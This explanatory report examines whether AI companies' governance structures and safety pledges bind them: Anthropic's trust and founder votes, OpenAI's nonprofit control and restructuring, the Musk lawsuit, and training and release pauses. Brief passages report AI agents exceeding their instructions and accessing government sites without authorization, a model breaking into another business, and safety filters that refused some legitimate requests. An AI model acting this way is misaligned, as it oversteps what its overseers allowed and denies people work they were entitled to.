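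Any four of the seven founders can decide how the share votes, because the decision requires only a majority (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If no majority agrees, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A shares. The share disappears once the number of founders remaining in the founders' company has been below three for 90 days.

After that, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would divide into three groups of directors with three-year terms. Investors who wanted to replace most of the directors outside the trust's control would then have to win more than one election. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point on. Until then, it shares control with the founders.

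This structure removes one important source of pressure. If Anthropic paused and its share price collapsed, a fund manager could not take over the board or force the company to resume. In the earlier model of one company's choice, the gain from continuing, G, no longer includes protecting the directors from being removed by stockholders.

But most of G remains. The founders' own shares were worth about $140 billion at the offering price. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, well above the earlier estimate of $517 billion, and its cash at $131 billion. That cash would cover a short pause, but not a long one in which the company still had to honor those contracts. The founders are free from investors' short-term demands, but Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its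 rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its own research.

The trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to Reuters, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating committee. This gives an executive more influence over who oversees her, though the trust can still choose its own directors whatever the committee recommends.

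### Who can overrule the trustees?

If others can dissolve a trust, its strength is limited by how hard it is for them to do so. In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to make major changes to the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, which the designers called a "failsafe".

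Later accounts of the failsafe differ, mostly because they describe different versions of the company's documents.

| Account | Rules described | What it takes to act without the trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Morley and colleagues | 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders, which grows over time |
| Longterm Wiki | Charter until November 2025 | 75% of the voting power, or another route involving majorities of founders' and investors' stock |
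| Longterm Wiki | Charter from November 2025 | 85% of the voting power on one of the routes |
| loops | Charter of September 2026 | No override in the charter, but presumably one in the unpublished trust agreement |
| Mowshowitz | S-1 of October 2026 | The founders and employees acting together |

The older figures fit the designers' stated plan to raise the required majority as the technology became more powerful and the need for commitment grew. Raising it from 75% to 85% reduced the share of votes stockholders needed to save the trust from just over 25% to just over 15%. Longterm Wiki also records that the 75% count excluded nonvoting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. Anthropic's scaling policy has moved in the opposite direction, with firmer promises for today's models than for the most powerful future ones.

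The September reading does not necessarily conflict with these figures. The charter that loops read protects the trust by allowing Class T shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust consents and large majorities of several other classes agree. But the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement were not public, and loops assumed that the trust agreement gave stockholders some way to end the trust, as the designers had said it did.

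The 85% figure should not be applied to the listed company. It comes from a charter that Anthropic has since amended, and the listing introduced founders' and employees' shares that did not exist when Anthropic wrote the rule. In Mowshowitz's account, the best available of the current position, the question is now whether the employees will side with the founders, rather than how many investors must agree. The number of employee votes the founders would need is probably the most important number in the whole structure.

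The change better protects the trust from outside investors, who can no longer reach a general majority without the founders, however much stock they buy, but it protects the trust much less from the founders. Anthropic may have kept the designers' other route, in which the trustees and stockholders agree on a change. If so, the founders' votes would normally decide whether the stockholders agree, and every way of changing the trust would involve the founders while the Class F share exists, although they could never change it alone.

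The founders set up the trust partly to limit their own later choices, but they can still ask employees to help them overrule it. Most employees own Anthropic stock or hope to, so they face the same financial temptation as the founders. They may still refuse, because they understand the risks better than any other group of voters and some joined because of the company's promises. The founders would have to persuade them openly, which would make overruling the trust embarrassing as well as difficult.

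### Is the trust powerless?

The most direct criticism of the trust came before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay originally published by AI Lab Watch, argues that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details, so it had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The essay puts the burden of proof on the company, which had often cited the trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit. It does not claim to prove that the trust was powerless.

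Morley and colleagues explain that they built in flexibility because the trust was so novel, and that the stockholders' override protects investors against the trustees' actions. Without it, investors might have been reluctant to provide billions of dollars to a company whose controllers they could never remove. These are good reasons for an override, but they don't justify keeping its terms secret. A promise that outsiders cannot inspect fails one of the basic tests of a binding commitment. The three lawyers also worked for Anthropic on the design, so their favorable view of it is unsurprising.

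Publishing the S-1 addressed part of the criticism. Outsiders can now see who holds which votes, and no investor can abolish the trust simply by buying shares. But a version of the essay's central point still holds, because Anthropic still has to show that the trust could do something the founders and employees both disliked.

Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, called the structure "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen" and "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. He said the founders' involvement in choosing the original trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Stokel-Walker adds that any change to the structure would need substantial agreement among several parties, which makes it more durable than a policy that a board can quickly rewrite.

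Morley and colleagues called the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and its powers support a modest view. The trust can prevent some kinds of betrayal, such as a sale to a buyer with no interest in safety, because these take time, require formal votes and are easy to recognize. It is much weaker against a series of launches that each seem defensible. Executives could get these past the board without abolishing the trust if the three other directors and one of the trust's four directors sided with them. If one of the trust's seats were empty, they wouldn't need any of the trust's directors, because the September charter gives the chief executive a tie-breaking vote.

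### What did the trust do when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment?

The February 2026 revision of the scaling policy was the clearest test of the trust so far, because Anthropic had to consult the trustees before removing its best-known safety commitment.

There is no public sign that the trustees objected, but neither they nor Anthropic had to publish their advice. They may have agreed with the company's reasons, which many thoughtful people found persuasive. They may also have objected in private and failed to change the decision, or won concessions that outsiders cannot see. Cuéllar had joined the trust only five weeks earlier, so he had little time to study the question.

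The trust was also poorly placed to resist the revision. Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so directors chosen by the trust could at best have tied with the others. If the same tie-breaking rule applied then, the chief executive, who had proposed the revision, would have cast the deciding vote. By then the trust had held the right to choose a majority of the board for fifteen months, and it could have filled its seats before the revision came up.

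The trust's visible actions came after the revision, in which Anthropic gave up its firmest promise to act on its risks. Two months later, in April, the trust appointed Narasimhan, and Anthropic expanded the trust's role in reviewing Risk Reports. The trustees may have asked for the larger role in return for accepting the revision, or Anthropic may have offered it to answer its critics. Either way, the trust gained more influence over how the company reports its risks.

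## Did nonprofit control hold OpenAI to its promises?

Nonprofit control held OpenAI to its promises only partly. From 2019, a nonprofit board with no duty to make money for investors had full legal control of OpenAI's business. In November 2023 the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back five days later. The nonprofit still controls the company, largely because two state attorneys general resisted a plan to end that control, but the old limit on investors' profits is gone.

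### The capped-profit design

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted someone other than Google to develop AGI, and agreed that the organization would not exist for anyone's private gain. By 2017 they doubted that donations could pay for the work. In March 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, saying it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit.

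Under OpenAI's design, people who stood to profit from continuing AI development were not supposed to decide whether to continue. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the for-profit subsidiary's duty to OpenAI's charter came first, even if this cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

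OpenAI also capped profits because it wanted most of the wealth from AGI to benefit everyone. Its first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and had no financial reason to push for growth beyond that. Below the cap, investors had as much reason to push for growth as those in any other company, and the cap was very high. In a January 2026 order (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*), the judge in a lawsuit by Musk wrote that it was "north of $250 billion" in total.

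OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the multiple was by then in single digits. The terms for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, broadly fit this.

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
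| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6, then rising |

A cap that rises 20% a year doubles about every four years. After ten increases, the 2023 cap would have passed $370 billion, so it would have restrained Microsoft less the longer OpenAI took to become profitable.

OpenAI had also reserved the right to change its structure. In 2019 it said it was "legally and personally" committed to the mission but might update the structure as the world changed. Sutskever expressed the same view in court in 2026, saying that "the mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026).

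### The board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, as O'Brien (2023) reported. Director Tasha McCauley later testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had believed the organization was "structured to resist pressure from investors", but that structure depended on executives keeping the board informed.

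Most of the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. He returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley and another independent director resigned. When Altman testified in 2026, Musk's lawyer pressed him about his conditions for coming back. California Insider reports that these included removing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

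WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal, found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", although his conduct "did not mandate removal". In the summary that OpenAI published, the firm criticized the directors for acting hastily, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Fortune (2024) reported that they also had not realized the dismissal would destabilize the company. One weakness of the review is that the two members of the new board who oversaw it, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had their seats because the old board had lost.

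Still, the criticism of the board's preparation is plausible, since directors who had talked to Microsoft and given employees a full explanation might have won. The dismissal also tested the board's power over the company rather than any particular safety promise, because it was not an attempt to enforce a pause. But a board that ordered a long pause would have needed the same employees and Microsoft to cooperate, and would have been asking them to give up more.

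### Why formal control was not enough

A board's legal power extends to what the organization owns, but by 2023 much of OpenAI's value lay in employees who could resign and computing power supplied by Microsoft. After creating the subsidiary, OpenAI had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. With its computing power and rights to commercialize the technology, Microsoft could offer employees who resigned a place to continue their work.

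Suppose directors score outcomes by how well they serve the nonprofit's mission. Keeping a chief executive they distrust scores 4, and replacing him while the staff stay scores 7. If they replace him and the staff take the work to a company with no such board, the score is 1. Replacing him is then worthwhile only if the staff are less than 50% likely to leave. If the work would stop when the staff left, a cautious board might score that outcome at 5, and no threat to leave would deter it. The OpenAI staff's threat was powerful because they could continue the work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

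The capped-profit design had made the employees' threat to quit more likely. It kept most directors free of financial interests, but it attracted employees with what OpenAI called "startup-like equity", which would lose value if the company were harmed. Many may have supported Altman for other reasons, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself. A nonprofit would have more leverage if it kept the model weights itself and could rent computers from several suppliers, though it still could not make anyone work for it.

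### The restructuring of October 2025

Before the board crisis, OpenAI's executives had considered removing the nonprofit's control. In February 2022, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that included taking the nonprofit out of "formal control". According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a similar plan became public in September 2024, and two months later OpenAI argued that it "must" restructure.

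The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities in their states. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* notes that either could have blocked the plan. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general succeeded where the old board had failed partly because their authority over the charity's assets did not depend on the staff's cooperation.

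OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. The company replaced its capped design with ordinary shares, which put no limit on what investors can earn. The foundation owns about a quarter of the shares, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

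Whether the foundation gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The table compares receiving a quarter of all payouts with receiving everything above a fixed cap of $250 billion.

| Total eventually paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a quarter of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $50 billion |
| $333 billion | $83 billion | $83 billion |
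| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $250 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The actual caps had grown as OpenAI took more investment. If they totaled $1 trillion, the old terms would have been better for the nonprofit only if payouts exceeded about $1.33 trillion. The foundation therefore gave up most of the benefit of extreme success for a stake that is valuable now. The change weakens restraint because investors no longer reach a point where further growth earns them nothing.

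### What the attorneys general required

Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions on which the state agreed not to object. California set out similar ones in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The most important were:

- **Safety decisions.** On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders. Ordinary PBC law would let them balance the two.
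- **Stopping a release.** The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- **Appointments.** Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- **Later changes.** The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the company's control or mission, or to the loss of its own right to appoint directors.

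These terms are stronger than a scaling policy that a company can rewrite alone. A San Francisco court decides disputes over the California agreement, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. The committee's power also addresses reinterpretation, since the committee can block a release even if a generous reading of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would allow it.

But the agreement lets the nonprofit's board give up the special shares through which it controls the company. California would get notice but would have no automatic veto. Delaware required only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, so the same people can hold most of the seats on both. The committee reviews safety during both development and deployment, but its explicit power to halt covers releases and does not clearly extend to training. Even a director who follows the rule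 to consider only the mission could conclude that the company must move quickly, because the mission includes bringing the benefits of AGI to everyone.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board did try to impose its judgment in 2023, but the outcome does little to weaken his point. Another group of critics, Not For Private Gain, was more favorable. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and called the revised plan "a substantial improvement" on the first, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

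The conditions do little about the weakness that defeated the old board. A court can hold OpenAI to its agreement, but it cannot stop employees from resigning if the committee blocks a model they want to release. OpenAI became somewhat less dependent on Microsoft, which gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing power. But OpenAI also committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, which makes a long pause more expensive.

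### Did OpenAI have to loosen the structure?

OpenAI's case rests on the cost of staying at the frontier. Musk gave about $38 million, while Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than 300 times as much. Without outside investors, OpenAI would probably have become a small laboratory with little influence over how others built AGI. Its lawyers argued in 2026 that it had restructured because it needed to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). They also noted that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether lack of money was keeping the nonprofit from pursuing any part of its mission.

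Critics reply that the structure was meant to resist the pressure for capital. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness Team until the company dissolved it in late 2024, testified that more computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said the nonprofit had given up significant value in the 2023 and 2025 deals without properly evaluating what it got in return. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove their version of the facts.

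OpenAI was probably right that the 2015 structure could not pay for frontier models. The case for removing the 2019 limits is weaker, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion while the nonprofit was in control and Microsoft's returns were capped. Investors might well have refused to provide the much larger sums OpenAI later sought if those limits had stayed. But OpenAI needed those sums to stay in a race, and it had promised in its charter to help a careful competitor win rather than race against it.

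### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI's founding promises were legally enforceable. He argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and share its technology openly. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop funding OpenAI without a firm commitment, and Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". That November, Brockman wrote privately that he did not want to say they were committed: "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." (A b-corp is a benefit corporation.)

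Some of the evidence weighed against Musk. He had proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, as its "cash cow", and he did not respond when Altman sent him the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that nobody had shown any restriction on Musk's gifts or any commitment to keep running the business as a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

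Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the claim seriously before the trial. In March 2025 she refused to block the restructuring because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). But she said that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip" toward Musk (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she ruled that a donor could sue to enforce such a trust. A gift for a specific purpose can create one, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not, and she left it to the trial to establish which kind Musk had made.

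The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had kept its promises. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a win for Musk could have forced OpenAI and Microsoft to return up to $150 billion to the nonprofit. He had also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

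The time limit for suing makes it very hard to enforce a promise that erodes gradually. Musk had three years to sue from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged breach. He sued in August 2024 and said he had learned its full extent only in 2023. OpenAI pointed to his suspicions in 2017 and to the subsidiary it announced in 2019. A donor who sues over the first small change may have little harm to show, but one who waits for a large change may be years too late. Musk was also an unusual donor, because he had the money for a long lawsuit and owned a competing AI company that stood to gain from it.

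Musk announced an appeal, and by late May his lawyers were also preparing for a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, was still on track to go public (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If it goes public before the courts finish, undoing the restructuring would also take value from people who bought shares after it took place.

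## Has a pledge ever made a company hold back?

Companies have held back AI models several times since 2025, and in two cases a written policy was plausibly part of the reason. Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its scaling policy required them. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 when it could not rule out that a model had reached the company's Critical level. Other delays, including the one Anthropic announced in November 2026, went beyond what the companies had promised.

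| Case | What the company held back | How long | Main cost | Did a written commitment require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Unfiltered use of Claude Opus 4 | Still in force | Engineering work, computing power, some refused legitimate requests | Yes |
| Google, May 2025 | General release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | About ten weeks | Later sales | It required tests, but no set delay |
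| Anthropic, April 2026 | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | At most seven months | Lost sales, free credits for selected users | No |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Parts of its research and training | Three weeks or less for the largest training run | Training time, extra monitoring | In part |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training of its top models and release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when announced | Training time, a later launch | Arguably |
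| Anthropic, November 2026 | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Part of its lead over rivals | No |

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model on May 22, 2025. It had not established that Opus 4 could seriously help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, but it could not rule this out, and the policy then in force put the burden of proof on the company.

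On the same day, Anthropic released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, with only the ASL-2 safeguards. The company, its competitors and the political climate were the same for both models, so the difference in safeguards probably came from the policy's test. Together with Karnofsky's account of how much work the filters took, this is the best evidence that a scaling policy has changed a company's behavior.

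The policy made Anthropic build safeguards, but these arrived together with Opus 4, and outsiders cannot tell whether the model would have come out earlier without them. Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard that month, which made it easier to meet. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution by treating its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology without proof that it had reached that level. Both companies had written rules for this situation, but both would also have faced lawsuits and public anger if a customer had used their models to make a weapon.

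### Mythos and Deep Think

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to selected technology firms and other organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project. A later version, Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9 and was among Anthropic's publicly available models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

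No pledge required the restriction. Anthropic had rewritten its scaling policy six weeks earlier, and none of the four thresholds in the new version concerns hacking. Defenders of flexible policies can fairly cite this case, since the company held back a valuable product on its own judgment soon after giving up its promise to pause. But Anthropic also had commercial reasons to start small, though these don't mean that its stated reason was false. A very large model takes many chips to serve, the selected firms included important business partners, and calling a model too dangerous for general sale advertises how capable it is.

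Google's nearest equivalent is the first version of Deep Think. Google announced it in May 2025, saying it was taking extra time for safety evaluations and would let trusted testers try the mode first. Subscribers got it on August 1. Google DeepMind's framework called for evaluations but set no waiting period. Google also limited the launch to its most expensive subscription, which suggests that running costs also constrained the release.

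### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August 2026 pause comes closest to how if-then commitments were meant to work. The Preparedness Framework requires a halt for Critical models, and OpenAI began restricting work while it was still unsure of Astra's rating. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The largest training run resumed on August 28, three weeks after OpenAI first said that Astra might be Critical.

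But OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the framework and the Hugging Face attack. A company whose models have just broken into another business has good reason to secure its research systems, even without a safety framework. The framework may have determined how far the pause went, or OpenAI may have used it to describe a pause it would have made anyway.

In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The framework arguably required the pause, because it calls for adequate safeguards throughout the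 development of a Critical model, but OpenAI cited the incidents as its reason.

The following Monday, the company also held back the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, so they don't help much in deciding how much unauthorized behavior to accept.

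The timing fits more than one explanation. OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day, and a company would normally want a new model to show there. On the same day, AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House, where looking responsible would help.

### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive announced several restrictions in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Press accounts disagreed about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay to training.

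The six weeks apply to training. In the paragraph quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The confusion probably arose because the essay also reported two other holds:

- **Release.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported this pause.
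- **Use by staff.** It had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

Anthropic wanted the weeks of training delay mainly to improve alignment and security, because it had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of both than it had at the time. Amodei said the delay was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

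Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical employees in recent months, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This may be a bigger sacrifice than the six weeks, because these people won't work on new capabilities while they are in their new jobs.

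Anthropic's scaling policy did not require any delay to training. Its remaining duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead applies only if the company has a "highly capable" model and a clear lead, and Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because of help from AI. The policy's threshold for automated research is similar, but it compares current progress with the pace before AI contributed much.

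Nine months after dropping its unilateral promise to pause, Anthropic waited because its safeguards were behind its models, which is roughly what the promise would have required. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without a rigid rule. But the old policy described the safeguards that would end a pause. This time, Anthropic decides whether its progress by January is good enough, and Amodei named no test that outsiders could apply.

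Amodei does make one if-then promise in the essay, that Anthropic would stop altogether if it ever came to believe safe AI was impossible to build. Nobody else could establish that Anthropic had broken this promise, because its trigger is the company's own belief.

### How much difference do six weeks make?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which, according to a footnote, will let it make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

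Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, put the effect much lower. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model for forecasting AI progress suggests that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's next model may arrive several weeks late while the research that leads to much more dangerous models continues at almost the same speed.

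Under its other new restriction, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and proposed that legislation require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that 14-day waits, if maintained throughout a period of very rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. By this measure, the 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay because it would apply to every new frontier model.

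The statistician Olle Häggström was much less impressed. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring Anthropic to a point where it could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by only 84 days, even if no useful research happened during them. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

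The rule may also delay work by less than 14 days. Anthropic would test a new model before relying on it for research anyway, so if testing took ten days, the rule would add only four. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier, and it could easily end the experiment.

### What does a delay signal if investors reward it?

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on the day of the announcement, and many early reports used that figure. By the close, the shares were up 15.9%, at $106.45. With about 16.9 billion shares, that added roughly $250 billion to the company's value. The week before, the price had briefly fallen below the $83 at which Anthropic first sold its shares, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters.

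A large enough reward can make a costly signal uninformative. Suppose a six-week delay leaves a careless company worse off by 5 and a careful one by only 2, because the careful one values the safety work it gets done. If onlookers reward the announcement with a benefit worth 3, only the careful company gains by delaying. If the benefit is worth 6, both gain, and the delay no longer shows which company is careful.

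But investors may not have been rewarding the delay. The share price may have risen because of rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts dismissed them. Investors may also have concluded that the next model must be very powerful, that stricter safety measures would protect Anthropic from lawsuits and regulation, or that a six-week delay would cost it little.

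Any judgment of Anthropic's motives should rest on what its executives expected when they decided to wait. They could not have known that the shares would rise 16%, and they might have feared a fall less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. But the rise should affect how outsiders interpret the next such announcement, because every AI company has now seen that a delay need not hurt its share price. This could make delays more common but less informative about companies' motives. On balance, that would be good for public safety, provided the delays are real.

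The announcement also went further than Anthropic's share prospectus had led some readers to expect. In October, Mowshowitz took the filing to mean that Anthropic would host outside evaluators but otherwise slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thought it understated the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Either it did, or Anthropic did not count six weeks as slowing down in the sense used in the prospectus.

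### The counterfactual problem

Outsiders can see a delay, but to tell whether a pledge caused it, they would have to know what the company would have done without the pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced into its choice in ways that are not obvious.

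Companies had reasons to hold back before they had scaling policies. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 from February to November 2019 because it feared misuse. Some of the restraint since 2023 would therefore probably have happened without these policies.

A company that is short of computing power can also look cautious. In September 2026, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with its rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that, at about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was so heavy. A pause would have been less of a sacrifice than usual, because chips that are not training a new model can often serve paying customers.

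Anthropic's delay has similar rival explanations. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. The release of two new models on November 9 is consistent with that but doesn't prove it. Another commenter noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn, which would have put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage if it waited. Critics were also putting pressure on the company. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it.

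Because a delay can have this many causes, it is weak evidence that a pledge binds a company. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the pledge is binding. If a bound company would delay 90% of the time and an unbound one 60% of the time, seeing a delay should raise the observer's estimate only to 60%. If an unbound company had so much to lose by waiting that it would delay only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%.

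Looking only at delays also makes the pledges seem more effective than they are. A fair count must include cases where a company went ahead even though it had arguably met the conditions for holding back. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex is one such case if critics read the company's framework correctly.

### Evidence that a pledge was binding

The most useful evidence would be a condition that a company stated before deciding whether to hold back. For example, Anthropic could publish the security and alignment standards it must meet before it starts training its next model in January. If it then waited until March because it had missed one of them, outsiders would have good reason to think the standard had caused the delay. If it started in March without explaining what had improved, the new date would look more like one chosen for convenience.

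Internal records of the original training schedule, the chips reserved for it, and how those chips were used instead could show whether Anthropic had really planned to start in November. The outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now working inside the company might be able to check this. If the delay were a pretense, an employee could also contradict the company's account, and another commenter on the post thought this would probably happen.

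OpenAI has published a record of its models' pretraining loss, and Anthropic's followed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss measures how well a model compresses text after pretraining, and it has fallen over time at both companies. If they keep publishing it, a long delay in development should appear as a gap before the next improvement. But loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error, so a company could keep making its models more capable while its published loss stayed the same.

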